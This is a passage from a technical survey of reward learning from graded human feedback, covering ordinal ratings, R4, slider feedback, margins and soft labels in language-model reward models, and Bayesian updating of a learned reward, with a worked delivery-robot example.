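At the demonstrated weight of w1 = 0.7, the delivery robot's trips A, B and C score 0.69, 0.60 and 0.41, which become 1, 0.679 and 0 after rescaling. The person used each level once, so the thresholds are halfway between neighbouring returns, at 0.339 and 0.839. With k = 10, trip A's exponent for "bad" is −10 × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.339) = −6.6. Its exponents for "neutral" and "good" are −1.1 and 0. Their exponentials, in the same order from "bad" to "good", are about 0.0014, 0.35 and 1, so "bad" has a probability of about 0.001 and the loss for this trip is −log 0.001, or about 6.9.

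| Trip | Rescaled return | P(bad) | P(neutral) | P(good) | The person's rating | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.001 | 0.257 | 0.742 | bad | 6.9 |
| B | 0.679 | 0.041 | 0.712 | 0.246 | good | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.945 | 0.055 | 0.0002 | neutral | 2.9 |

The total loss is 11.2. It falls to a minimum of 0.55 when w1 is 0.476. The value of k affects how much a surprising rating adds to the loss. For example, trip A's loss at the demonstrated weight would be 1.5 with k = 1 and about 20 with k = 30.

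### How the formula uses the order

White and colleagues state that a level's probability is highest when the return is in the middle of its range. That is not so for the outermost levels. If one multiplies out the products, every exponent contains the same term −k R̃², which cancels. The odds between two neighbouring levels are then

log(Q(i+1) / Q(i)) = k (b_(i+2) − b_i)(R̃ − b_(i+1)).

At the threshold between two adjacent levels, both ratings are equally likely, and the odds shift steadily towards the higher level as the return rises. The probability of "bad" is therefore highest at a return of 0 and that of "good" at a return of 1, while the probability of each level in between peaks inside its range.

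In White and colleagues' formula, the probabilities of all the levels depend on a single return, so larger mistakes produce a larger loss. Trip A's loss would have been 1.4 instead of 6.9 if the person had rated it neutral instead of bad. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, argues that cross-entropy ignores how close levels are to each other, although a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. That objection holds for a classifier that scores each level separately, but not for this formula.

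### Tests with simulated ratings

White and colleagues compared their rating method with learning from choices on two simulated robots, the two-legged Walker and the four-legged Quadruped. A program stood in for the rater and graded segments by their true return, using evenly spaced thresholds. Each method received 1,000 answers for Walker and 2,000 for Quadruped, and the researchers averaged results over ten runs. For Walker, more rating levels helped, and ratings with five or six levels outperformed choices. For Quadruped, ratings outperformed choices with two or three levels but did worse with more. They suspect that the evenly spaced thresholds caused this decline. They also tested the method with people.

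A rater watches two behaviours to make a comparison but only one to give a rating, so counting answers understates the advantage of ratings in viewing time. However, the simulated rater never made a mistake, no matter how many levels it had to tell apart.

White and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not try to distinguish between segments with the same rating, and that people may put very different numbers of segments in each level. Early in training, nearly all the behaviour is bad, so the reward model has few good examples to learn from.

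### One behaviour from each level

Kharyal and colleagues dispense with thresholds. Their method, R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), relies only on the order of the ratings. At each training step it draws one trajectory at random from each level, predicts their returns and ranks them from 0 for the lowest to n − 1 for the highest. If the reward model is right, each trajectory's rank equals its rating. The loss is the average squared difference between the two:

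L = (1/n) Σ_i (rank(τ_i) − c(τ_i))².

At w1 = 0.7, the delivery robot's reward ranks A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, while the person's ratings are 0, 2 and 1. The loss is ((2 − 0)² + (1 − 2)² + (0 − 1)²) / 3 = 2. If w1 falls below 4/7, B overtakes A and the loss drops to 2/3. Below 1/2, C also overtakes A, so every rank matches its rating and the loss is 0. Below 3/7, C overtakes B and the loss rises to 2/3.

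The loss therefore changes in steps and is flat in between. A neural network learns by following the slope of its loss, so it can't learn where the loss is flat. R4 solves this with soft ranks, which change smoothly as the returns change. For example, three trajectories with exact ranks of 0, 1 and 2 might have soft ranks of 0.2, 1.1 and 1.7. If two returns move closer together, so do their soft ranks. More smoothing makes the ranks less accurate. Each update averages the loss over 64 such draws to make learning steadier.

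Without thresholds, the rating levels can change. A rater can add a level after seeing a behaviour worse than any so far, or merge levels that no longer seem worth separating. Trajectories with the same rating may also have quite different returns, since R4 never compares them.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4's loss picks out the right set of rewards under three assumptions. The rater has a fixed reward function and sorts trajectories into levels by their return without any errors. The reward model is able to represent that function. The ranking procedure returns exact ranks. Let 𝓡 be the set of reward functions for which

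c(τ_a) < c(τ_b) implies return(τ_a) < return(τ_b)

for every pair of rated trajectories. The theorem states that the rewards which minimise R4's loss are exactly those in 𝓡. The solution is complete, because it leaves out no reward that agrees with the ratings, and minimal, because it includes none that disagrees.

The proof is short. If a reward puts all the levels in the right order, any draw of one trajectory per level has ranks equal to its ratings, so the loss is 0. Conversely, if the loss is 0 for every draw, then every pair of trajectories with different ratings is in the right order, because each such pair occurs in some draw. A second theorem allows soft ranks that are off by up to ε, if ε is below (√(2n) − 2)/(n − 2). This limit is about 0.45 for n = 3 levels and 0.31 for n = 10.

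A minimal set can still contain many rewards. For the delivery robot, it contains every w1 between 3/7 and 1/2, and R4 provides no basis for choosing among these values. No method can narrow the range from these ratings without assuming something more about the person.

White and colleagues' loss does rest on more assumptions, which can make it exclude the true reward. Kharyal and colleagues show this with a counterexample in which the true returns of a level lie slightly away from the middle of its range. Their argument relies on the statement about midpoints, which fails for the outermost levels, but their conclusion holds for the delivery robot. If the person's real weight on speed is 0.44, the reward orders the trips correctly, so its loss under R4 is 0. Under White and colleagues' formula with k = 10, its loss is 1.19, compared with 0.55 at w1 = 0.476, where trip C's return is halfway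 between the other two. The formula gives the wrong reward a lower loss because it spaces the three trips evenly. With one trip in each level, it gives the same answer as a regression on 0, 1 and 2, despite its flexible thresholds.

The comparison of both methods in the theorem assumes a rater who never errs, which suits R4, whereas White and colleagues designed their formula for a rater who makes mistakes. If people's errors followed the formula and the thresholds were right, minimising cross-entropy over enough ratings would favour the true reward.

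### When the rater makes mistakes

Error-free ratings are a strong assumption. If the person presses "bad" for trip B by mistake, C becomes the only trip rated above "bad", and the ratings imply that w1 is below 3/7. The true value is then outside the range, and the robot learns to crawl. With hundreds of ratings from a fallible person, probably no reward agrees with all of them, in which case 𝓡 is empty and the theorem gives no guidance.

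R4's loss still has a minimum in that case. Kharyal and colleagues work out its average over the rater's errors. If μ(τ) is the average rating that trajectory τ would get over many attempts, then

E[(rank(τ) − c(τ))²] = (rank(τ) − μ(τ))² + Var(c(τ)).

The variance does not depend on the reward, so the loss pulls each trajectory's rank towards its average rating. The order is correct as long as better trajectories get better ratings on average, even if many individual ratings are wrong. A systematic error, such as always overrating fast trips, would not average out. R4 also draws trajectories according to the ratings they received, so errors affect which trajectories it compares. The calculation leaves out this effect.

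An experiment on balancing a two-part pendulum is consistent with this analysis. The researchers moved a random share of the simulated ratings up or down by one level. R4 with 80% of the ratings changed did about as well as White and colleagues' method with 10% changed. But R4 should handle this kind of noise best, because errors that are equally likely in either direction leave the average ratings in the right order.

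### R4's simulated results

Kharyal and colleagues first compared the two losses on fixed sets of rated trajectories, with five runs for each of three tasks. They measured final return and learning speed (the area under the learning curve). On each task, R4 was significantly better than White and colleagues' method on only one of these measures. For example, its final return was higher in Reacher, where a robot arm moves to a target (−19.9 against −39.1, p = 0.04). In the pendulum task, it learned faster but reached a similar final return.

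They then collected simulated feedback throughout training on six tasks, again with five runs each. Besides White and colleagues' method, they included three methods that learn from plain choices between two behaviours (PEBBLE, SURF and QPA). All the methods received the same number of answers, so the simulated rater had to evaluate twice as many behaviours for the three that use choices.

| Task | R4 | White and colleagues' method | Best method using choices |
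|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

These are average final returns under the true reward. Kharyal and colleagues report that R4's returns were significantly higher than those of all four other methods in four of the six tasks. In the two Quadruped tasks, White and colleagues' method did about as well. Kharyal and colleagues also report that R4 learned significantly faster than every other method in three tasks, but their p-values support this only for Humanoid.

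The paper overstates the statistical significance of the differences in final returns. In Walker's walking task, the gap between R4 and QPA is 109, with standard deviations of 173 and 199. With five runs of each method, the p-value would be about 0.4, but the paper reports 0.005. The test appears to have counted many episodes from the same run as independent results. This matters little in Humanoid, where the gap is so large, but where the gaps are smaller, there are too few runs to tell which method is better.

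Two other features of the set-up favour R4. Its simulated rater made no mistakes, and it sorted the first 40 segments of Walker's walking task into as many as 16 levels and later ones into 10, with narrower levels for poor behaviour. A perfect rating on ten levels can carry up to 3.3 bits, compared with one bit for a choice. White and colleagues' method also did much worse here than elsewhere. Other researchers used it with a different learning algorithm and 2,000 or fewer ratings to train Walker to returns of 600 to 900. Part of the difference in the table may therefore come from how sensitive that method is to its settings, rather than from a limit on what it can learn.

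The reward that ranks behaviour most accurately does not always produce the best agent. Kharyal and colleagues measured how closely each learned reward's ranking of the training trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. For Cheetah, PEBBLE's reward scored 0.88 and R4's scored 0.60, yet the agent trained with R4 ran considerably better. In the other two tasks they examined, R4's reward matched best. The researchers also trained agents on people's ratings, and R4 again did better than White and colleagues' method.

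### Variants from 2025

Several methods from 2025 keep White and colleagues' framework and change one part of it. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) replaces the product in each exponent with the squared distance from the middle of the level, (R̃ − (b_i + b_(i+1))/2)². After the common terms cancel, the new formula differs from the old one only by a fixed factor that makes wide levels less likely, so the two are identical if all levels are equally wide. When the widths differ, the rating with the highest predicted probability no longer changes exactly at the threshold.

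Rose and colleagues also varied the settings, using three to five runs in many of the tests. With the original formula, a k near 1 worked best in four of six combinations of task and number of levels, though several differences were small. Wu and colleagues used k = 30, so there is no agreed value. On Cheetah, performance also changed when the researchers made the simulated rater stricter or more lenient by raising or lowering the return needed for each rating, even though the rater's order of preference stayed the same.

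Wu and colleagues combine classification with regression. They turn a rating y into a target return by adding it up over the steps of the segment and taking a logarithm:

target = log(1 + α × y × number of steps), with α = 0.5.

The reward model then minimises a weighted sum of White and colleagues' loss, L_class, and the squared error from the target, L_reg:

L = L_class / (2λ_1²) + log λ_1 + L_reg / (2λ_2²) + log λ_2.

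The algorithm learns λ_1 and λ_2 along with the reward. For a fixed loss, the best λ² equals that loss, so the part that currently fits better gets more weight. The logarithms stop the algorithm from making both λs very large and ignoring the ratings.

The regression again imposes a spacing between ratings that nothing the rater did supports. For a 50-step segment, ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have targets of 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3, so the target rises about five times as much from a rating of 0 to 1 as from 1 to 2. Wu and colleagues chose logarithmic targets to keep training stable when most early segments have low ratings.

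In simulations of six tasks, the combination nevertheless consistently outperformed White and colleagues' method. The tests used two to six levels, with 2,000 simulated ratings and ten runs for each setting. With a suitable number of levels, the combination also outperformed an agent trained on the true reward. Learning the weights usually worked better than fixing them or using one loss alone, but a simpler version did slightly better in a few cases, such as Walker with some numbers of levels.

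Ratings can also guide the policy directly. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, leave the reward model unchanged and add a term meant to push the agent away from behaviour rated below the top level. The push is strongest for the lowest level and roughly halves with each level above it. The algorithm summarises the trajectories in each level as a bell-shaped distribution and measures how far the agent's current behaviour is from it. Adding the term improved average returns in 22 of 24 combinations of task and number of levels, over ten runs each, but many of the gains were within the margin of error. The largest gain, 226% for Quadruped with five levels, is doubtful because the paper reports the same result, 742.05 ± 50.99, for Walker with four levels, which suggests a copying error.

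Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, take a different approach and classify whole trajectories without thresholds. Each level i has its own weights w_i on the trajectory's features φ(τ), and

P(i) = exp(w_i·φ(τ)) / Σ_j exp(w_j·φ(τ)).

This formula doesn't require level 2 to lie between levels 1 and 3, so the model has to learn the order from the data, and it needs a separate set of weights for every level. The reward is the expected rating, Σ_i i·P(i), which still treats the levels as evenly spaced.

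Elahi and colleagues prove that the agent's total shortfall against the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so the average shortfall per attempt shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect the environment, and the constants in the bound grow exponentially with the permitted size of the weights. In their experiments, they used a much smaller margin for uncertainty than these constants give. The agent learned to collect three coins and reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid while avoiding a dangerous square. It learned from simulated ratings with four or six levels, and did so more slowly when some ratings were random.

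The advantage of this approach is that the reward applies to the whole trajectory and need not be a sum over its steps, so it can represent a judgement that depends only on a trip's worst moment. But the best action may then depend on what has already happened, which an agent that sees only its present situation cannot take into account. Elahi and colleagues restricted their experiments to such agents because searching over policies with memory quickly becomes impractical on long tasks.

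## Learning from how much better one behaviour is than another

The person who rated the delivery robot's trips put B first, C second and A last. That order is enough to choose among the three trips, but not to choose between a certain outcome and a risky one. Suppose a shortcut through a market usually gives a trip like B, but one like A on crowded days, while the ordinary road always gives a trip like C. Whether the shortcut is worth the risk depends on how much better B is than C and how much worse A is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives choices of this kind as a reason for learning how strong a preference is. It adds that strength helps even when nothing is uncertain. If a person strongly prefers X to Z but only slightly prefers X to Y, then Y must be better than Z, even though nobody compared the two.

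### A slider between two trips

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the choice between two trajectories with a slider. The person watches trajectories P and Q and moves the slider towards the better one, going further the stronger the preference. The slider's position ψ runs from −1 (a strong preference for Q) through 0 (no preference) to 1 (a strong preference for P). For a person who makes no errors, the model is

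ψ = (R_P − R_Q) / (α·δ), cut off at −1 and 1.

R_P and R_Q are the two returns, and δ is the largest reward gap, the difference in return between the best and worst available trajectories. The saturation parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of δ at which the person pushes the slider all the way. With α = 1, they do this only when comparing the best trajectory with the worst, while with α = 0.25 they do it for any pair whose returns differ by at least a quarter of δ.

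Real people are less exact, so the model adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to ψ and rounds the result to the nearest notch. Notches 0.1 apart give 21 positions, which can convey up to 4.4 bits. Notches 1 apart leave only "P", "Q" and "about equal", which Wilde and colleagues call soft choice. The robot isn't given the weights, α or δ, but it can compute δ for each candidate set of weights. It can then calculate the probability of an answer for every combination of weights and α, and use the answer it receives to update the probabilities of those combinations.

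### Half the range or a single value

If the person simply chooses trip C over trip A, the robot learns only that w1 is below 1/2, which cuts the range of possible weights in half. Now suppose the person moves a slider to 0.72 in favour of C, and that α = 1, so the end of the scale is the gap between B and A. Then C's lead over A is 0.72 times B's lead over A:

0.7 − 1.4·w1 = 0.72 × (0.4 − 0.7·w1),

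which gives w1 ≈ 0.46. The three ratings had left everything from 0.43 to 0.50 open. The slider answer also rules out the weights below 3/7, because C would then be the best trip and the person would have pushed the slider to the end.

C's return is 72% of the way from A's to B's, so the shortcut is the better route only if it gives a trip like B more than 72% of the time.

With ten features instead of two, a choice still removes only one side of the space of weights, while a slider answer short of the end leaves only a slice of that space with one dimension fewer. Pushing the slider all the way gives an inequality, as a choice does, but a tighter one, because the gap must be at least α·δ. Wilde and colleagues prove that when answers contain no errors, the worst estimate consistent with a set of slider answers is never worse than the worst one consistent with the corresponding choices.

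If α is unknown and could take any value, the answer of 0.72 fits every w1 from 0.46 up to almost 0.50. A second answer determines both α and w1. If the person also rates B over C at 0.28, then α is 1 and w1 is 0.46. If they rate it at 0.71 instead, α is 0.7 and w1 is about 0.48.

Errors are a bigger problem. In a pilot with three people, a σ of 0.35 best predicted their answers. An error of that size in either direction would put the estimate from the first slider answer anywhere between 0.43 and 0.48, a range not much narrower than the one from the ratings.

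### Simulated drivers and a robot that serves drinks

Wilde and colleagues first tested the slider on a simulated car with ten features, such as lane keeping, smoothness and distance from another car. They drew 71 sets of preferences, gave each four values of α, and set σ to 0.1. They measured alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, which is 1 when both point the same way. After 20 queries chosen to be as informative as possible, alignment was .77 with soft choice and .86 with the slider, or angles of about 40 and 31 degrees. (A table in the paper's appendix gives .79 and .90 for the same comparison.) With random queries, alignment was .64 with soft choice and .75 with the slider.

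The gain in behaviour was smaller. Trajectories planned with the weights learned from soft choice earned 97% of the best possible reward, compared with 100% for the slider. In the soft-choice condition, the simulated person answered "about equal" whenever the slider would have been less than halfway to the end, although a real person might well notice smaller differences. This threshold probably did not hurt soft choice much, since forcing a choice every time gave slightly worse results.

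They then asked people to train a Fetch robot, a one-armed mobile robot, to serve a drink. Participants watched pairs of videos online that differed in the drink, the robot's speed, how high it lifted the drink and whether it passed over a pan. Each person answered ten queries per method, saw the trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest, and answered ten more slider queries as a test. The first study had 18 participants and compared the slider with soft choice on random queries. The second had 14 and used informative queries for both methods.

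| | Study 1: slider | Study 1: soft choice | Study 2: slider | Study 2: soft choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the test answers | −36.2 | −51.2 | −28.8 | −46.0 |
| "Fits my preferences" (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease of use (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Expressiveness (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The rewards learned from sliders predicted people's answers better, giving each test answer about 4.5 times the probability, on average, in the first study and about 5.6 times in the second. The test consisted of slider answers, which might have favoured the slider, but the slider rewards also predicted answers better on a smaller test that mixed both kinds of answer. People nevertheless liked the resulting trajectories about equally well, found the slider harder to use, and did not find it more expressive.

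Wilde and colleagues suggest that the task was so simple that ten queries of either kind were enough to find a trajectory people liked. Predicting how someone would compare two mediocre trajectories requires a more accurate reward than finding a good trajectory does. If this explanation is right, the slider would help mainly in harder tasks, or when the robot has to choose among options that are all flawed. A single comparison still conveys little information, so Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, has the robot select its queries.

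### Margins for language models

Developers of language models collect graded comparisons on a much larger scale. Here the behaviour is a written response to a prompt, which the reward model scores. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a dataset of over a million comparisons. Raters chose the better of two responses and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure".

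Meta's engineers used these marks to set a margin m. If d is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

loss = −log F(d − m), where F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

With m = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A margin raises the gap the model has to reach before a pair stops having much effect on training. *APLOT* (2025) shows that the gradient with respect to the gap d has size 1 − F(d − m). At a gap of 3, this is 0.05 without a margin and 0.5 with a margin of 3.

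The engineers tried margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four marks, and also margins three times as large. Accuracy at predicting which response raters preferred rose from 62.5% to 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. On pairs marked "significantly better", it rose from 79.1% to 80.4% with the small margins and 80.7% with the large ones, but the large margins slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs. Margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which the report flags as a concern because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

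Meta later dropped the idea. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that margins helped less as the amount of data grew. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, raters for Llama 3 still marked four levels of preference, but training merged the top two and discarded the others. Lambert writes that the most common practice is still to reduce the marks to "chosen" and "rejected".

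### What a loss makes of "slightly better"

Engineers have two other simple ways to use the marks. One is to multiply the loss by a weight, such as 3 for a strong preference and 1 for a slight one, which has the same effect as counting the strong comparison three times. The other is a soft label, a training label p between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no:

loss = −p·log F(d) − (1 − p)·log F(−d).

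This loss is lowest when F(d) = p, so each label p corresponds to a particular reward gap d. *Beyond Binary Preferences* gives 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 as typical labels for four levels. These correspond to gaps of 0.6, 1.1, 1.7 and 2.9, so evenly spaced labels produce unevenly spaced reward gaps.

The methods differ most on weak preferences. The table shows the loss for a pair that a rater marked "slightly better", at three gap sizes. The last row uses an ordered logit, the threshold model from the previous section, with illustrative thresholds at ±0.5 and ±2.

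| Method | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choice, or a weight of 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Margin of 1 | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Soft label of 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.26 |
| Ordered logit | 1.35 | 1.04 | 3.31 |

A margin sets a minimum gap between the two responses' rewards. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so a rating of "slightly better" doesn't limit how large the gap can get. Weighting the loss doesn't limit it either. Soft labels and thresholds, like the slider's equation, penalise gaps that are too large as well as gaps that are too small.

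In each of the first three methods, the engineer must supply the numbers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which covers training a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, uses evenly spaced margins of 1, 2, 3 and so on by default. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes using 1, 3 and 10 for slightly better, better and much better. It calls these numbers margins, but its formula uses them as weights. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids fixed numbers by recording which of two preferences is stronger and deriving the margins from those comparisons.

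*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that, on pairs with a strong preference, margins helped only a little on their own but worked particularly well when combined with soft labels. The soft labels kept the model from fitting these easy pairs too quickly.

### Learned thresholds

*Beyond Binary Preferences*, published in March 2026, learns the spacing from the data. It uses the ordered logit formula but replaces the return of one behaviour with the gap d between two responses. With K degrees of preference in each direction, there are 2K thresholds, and the level between the two innermost ones means "about equal". If the thresholds are ±0.5 and ±2 and d is 1, the probabilities are 35% for "slightly better", 27% for "much better", 20% for "about equal" and 18% in total for the two levels that favour the other response.

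The paper derives two losses. The first is the negative log-likelihood, −log P(level), which assumes the formula correctly describes how people answer. The second, the all-threshold loss, adds a penalty of −log F(x) for every threshold, where x is how far the gap lies on the correct side of that threshold and is negative on the wrong side. This loss does not model how likely each answer is. With a gap of 5, a "slightly better" pair is on the wrong side of one threshold, while a "much worse" pair is on the wrong side of all four and so receives a far larger penalty.

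If the model already places every pair at the right level, scaling up all the scores and thresholds keeps pushing both losses towards zero, so training would never converge. The paper therefore adds a penalty on the squared size of the thresholds, which also stops the scores from growing indefinitely. It also tests symmetric thresholds, so that "slightly better" and "slightly worse" cover gaps of the same size in opposite directions.

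The experiments used three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two datasets with seven levels of preference, and two benchmarks of reward-model accuracy, giving twelve average scores per method. The likelihood loss with symmetric thresholds scored best in seven cases, and the all-threshold loss scored best in one, by 0.001. Hand-set margins, weights or soft labels scored best in the other four. Learned thresholds look like the best default, but their lead is not reliable because each result comes from a single training run.

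The evidence that the model learned degrees of preference is clearer. On 448 held-out comparisons, it predicted the exact level of preference 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When the researchers fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with margins, weights or soft labels, the best figures were 16.1% and 48.7%. The thresholds therefore have to shape the scores during training.

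In one comparison, the new method also made 282 ranking errors, compared with 433 for the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and the average score gap in those errors fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The number of errors is more informative than the gap, because halving every score would halve the gap without correcting any errors, and the penalty on the thresholds keeps scores small.

### How much stated strength adds

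Ranking accuracy may not depend much on the exact level a rater marks. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that shifting every training label by one level left average accuracy on one benchmark between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested stated strength more directly. Their method assigns no numbers to it. It sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest, within a group where the signal means the same thing, such as the answers of one rater. It then trains the reward model to give stronger comparisons larger gaps. The probability that comparison i comes first in its group is

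P(i is strongest) = exp(d_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(d_j)),

and the calculation repeats for the comparisons that remain. The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always comes last and so pushes the real gaps above zero. For a group of one, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

Four of the 227 crowdworkers judged each pair of responses and marked their preference as slight or clear. Over 30 training runs, using this stated strength raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Measuring strength by agreement among the four raters instead raised accuracy by 3.0 points. Using the time people took to answer did not help, perhaps because they were also filling in other questions.

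These benchmarks check only which response gets the higher score, so they can't show whether the gaps between scores are the right size. An agent needs accurate gaps to choose between a safe route and a risky one. Kaufmann and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots and a driving task, using true differences in return as the measure of preference strength, but many of the improvements were within the margin of error.

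### Soft labels as shares and as scores

Liu and colleagues define a soft label as the share of the population that would prefer the first response, so they propose telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer it. They assume only that labels are right on average. For example, if 80% of people prefer the first response and the only labels are 0, 0.5 and 1, raters could satisfy the assumption by answering 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the rest.

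Under that assumption, finer labels reduce noise. A yes-or-no label for a 75% preference is 1 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, while a label of 0.75 has the same average but doesn't vary. Liu and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on finer labels has no greater capacity to fit random noise than one trained on yes-or-no labels, which tightens the guarantee on how well it generalises.

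In the experiments, one small model's accuracy on unfamiliar data was 76.7% with two levels, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. A second model's accuracy rose from 82.4% with two levels to 85.8% with three, and five levels added almost nothing. However, a larger reward model generated all the labels in a way that satisfied the assumption. The results therefore show that the loss works when the labels are right on average, but the experiments did not test whether people's labels meet that condition.

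Soft labels can also come directly from collected preference probabilities, which a reward model described in *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) uses as its training targets.

*Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) lets a preference label take any value from 0 to 1, where earlier work had allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1. It tests this on five simulated robots with 700 or 1,400 labels. The agents achieved higher returns than those trained on fixed labels in every task except Hopper, where all the methods did about equally well. With 1,400 labels, the two-legged Walker's return was higher by about 1,000. A regression model could also supply 30% of the labels, but not half, without much loss in most tasks.

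Cao and colleagues describe their labels as showing how much better one segment is, but their formula for simulated labels measures something else. It takes the return of the winning segment, rescales it so that low returns become 0 and high returns become 1, and sets

label = 0.5 + 0.5 × (the winner's rescaled return).

Once the winner is known, the loser's return does not affect the label. For the delivery robot's trips at w1 = 0.46, with returns scaled so that A's is 0 and B's is 1, B against C gets a label of 1 and C against A gets 0.86, although the gap in return is two and a half times as large in the second comparison. The labels thus combine a choice with a rating of the winner. This extra information may well explain the higher returns, but the experiment does not test graded comparisons.

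### Vague, unsure or divided

A fuzzy judgement applies a vague description to some degree, as when a person calls a trip "somewhat safe". A robot that passes a pedestrian at two metres is safe and one that passes at ten centimetres is unsafe, but one that passes at sixty centimetres is somewhere in between. Fuzzy logic represents this as a degree of membership between 0 and 1, here perhaps 0.5. The same number can also express uncertainty or disagreement about whether the trip was safe, and the reward should be different in each case.

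If the label reflects vagueness, the person saw the robot pass at sixty centimetres and considers that distance borderline. Watching the video again would not change their judgement. The reward for sixty centimetres should lie about halfway between the rewards for a safe distance and a dangerous one.

A rater may instead be unsure what happened. Suppose a van blocked the camera, and the rater can't tell whether the robot passed at two metres or at ten centimetres. The label of 0.5 is then no reason to lower the reward for two metres or raise it for ten centimetres. The remedy is to use another camera angle or leave the trip out of the data.

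When the residents disagree, half are certain that sixty centimetres is safe and half are certain that it isn't. None of them holds the middle view, and whether the reward should reflect it depends on how the designer combines their grades.

Comparisons raise the same problem, because a soft label of 0.5 moves the two returns closer together. That is right when the person finds two trips equally good, but wrong when the person could not see one of them. It can also be wrong for a divided group. If half the group prefers the first trip by 3 points and the other half prefers the second by 1, the votes are tied, but the average preference favours the first by 1 point, provided everyone's points are worth the same.

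Agreement can also make a preference look stronger than it is. Everyone might slightly prefer the trip that arrives two seconds sooner. If the label is the share of people who prefer that trip, it equals 1, and training keeps widening the gap between the two trips' learned rewards despite the tiny difference in arrival time. A rater who followed Liu and colleagues' guideline would have to give this slight preference the strongest label.

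Many datasets do not record whether a person saw little or no difference or was unsure, and no choice of loss can recover that distinction afterwards. The lowest mark in *Llama 2* covers both "negligibly better" and "unsure", and the middle level in *Beyond Binary Preferences* covers both "about equal" and "unsure". Cao and colleagues say in one place that a label of 0.5 means the person cannot judge, and in another that it means the segments do not differ.

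Asking two questions would keep them apart: how much better one behaviour is, and how sure the rater is of having judged it correctly. The first answer can set the soft label p and the second a weight c between 0 and 1:

loss = −c × [p·log F(d) + (1 − p)·log F(−d)].

A clear tie has p = 0.5 and c = 1, so training on it moves the two returns closer together. When the rater's view is blocked, c = 0 and the comparison has no effect on the learned reward. Disagreement between raters doesn't need a separate label if the dataset stores each rater's answers instead of their average.

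## Correcting a reward that was learned earlier

The delivery robot had learned a reward from demonstrations before anyone graded its trips. People had steered it briskly, which suggested a weight on speed of w1 = 0.7. The person's three grades later put w1 between 0.43 and 0.50. Fitting the reward to the grades alone discards whatever was right in the demonstrations and relies entirely on three grades. An engineer can instead start with the estimate from the demonstrations and adjust it after each grade, by more if the earlier reward made that grade unlikely.

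### A grade as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. Each candidate reward r has a prior probability P(r), which here comes from the demonstrations. A rater model supplies P(grade | r), the probability of the grade if r is what the person wants. The updated (posterior) probability is

P(r | grade) = P(grade | r) × P(r) / Σ P(grade | r′) × P(r′),

where the sum runs over all the candidates r′.

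Suppose there are only two candidate rewards, a brisk one with w1 = 0.7 and a balanced one with w1 = 0.46. Based on the demonstrations, the brisk reward has a probability of 0.8 and the balanced reward 0.2. The person then grades trip A "bad". The brisk reward ranks A highest of the three trips, so the rater model gives "bad" a probability of 0.05 under that reward, compared with 0.7 under the balanced one. Multiplying each reward's probability by the probability of the grade gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the brisk reward and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the balanced one. The probability of the brisk reward therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.14), or about 0.22.

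This is enough to change the robot's choice of trip. The expected value of w1 drops from 0.65 to 0.51, which lowers trip A's expected score from 0.66 to 0.56. Trip B now has the highest expected score, at 0.60.

A stronger prior takes more grades to overturn. If the demonstrations had given the brisk reward a probability of 0.99, one "bad" would have lowered it only to 0.88, and a second to 0.34. Multiplying the probabilities of several grades assumes that each grade is a new judgement. A person who grades the same recording twice mostly repeats the same opinion, and the formula would count it twice. No number of grades can raise the probability of a reward whose prior probability is zero, including every reward the engineer left out of the candidates.

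### Demonstrations, pushes and grades in one formula

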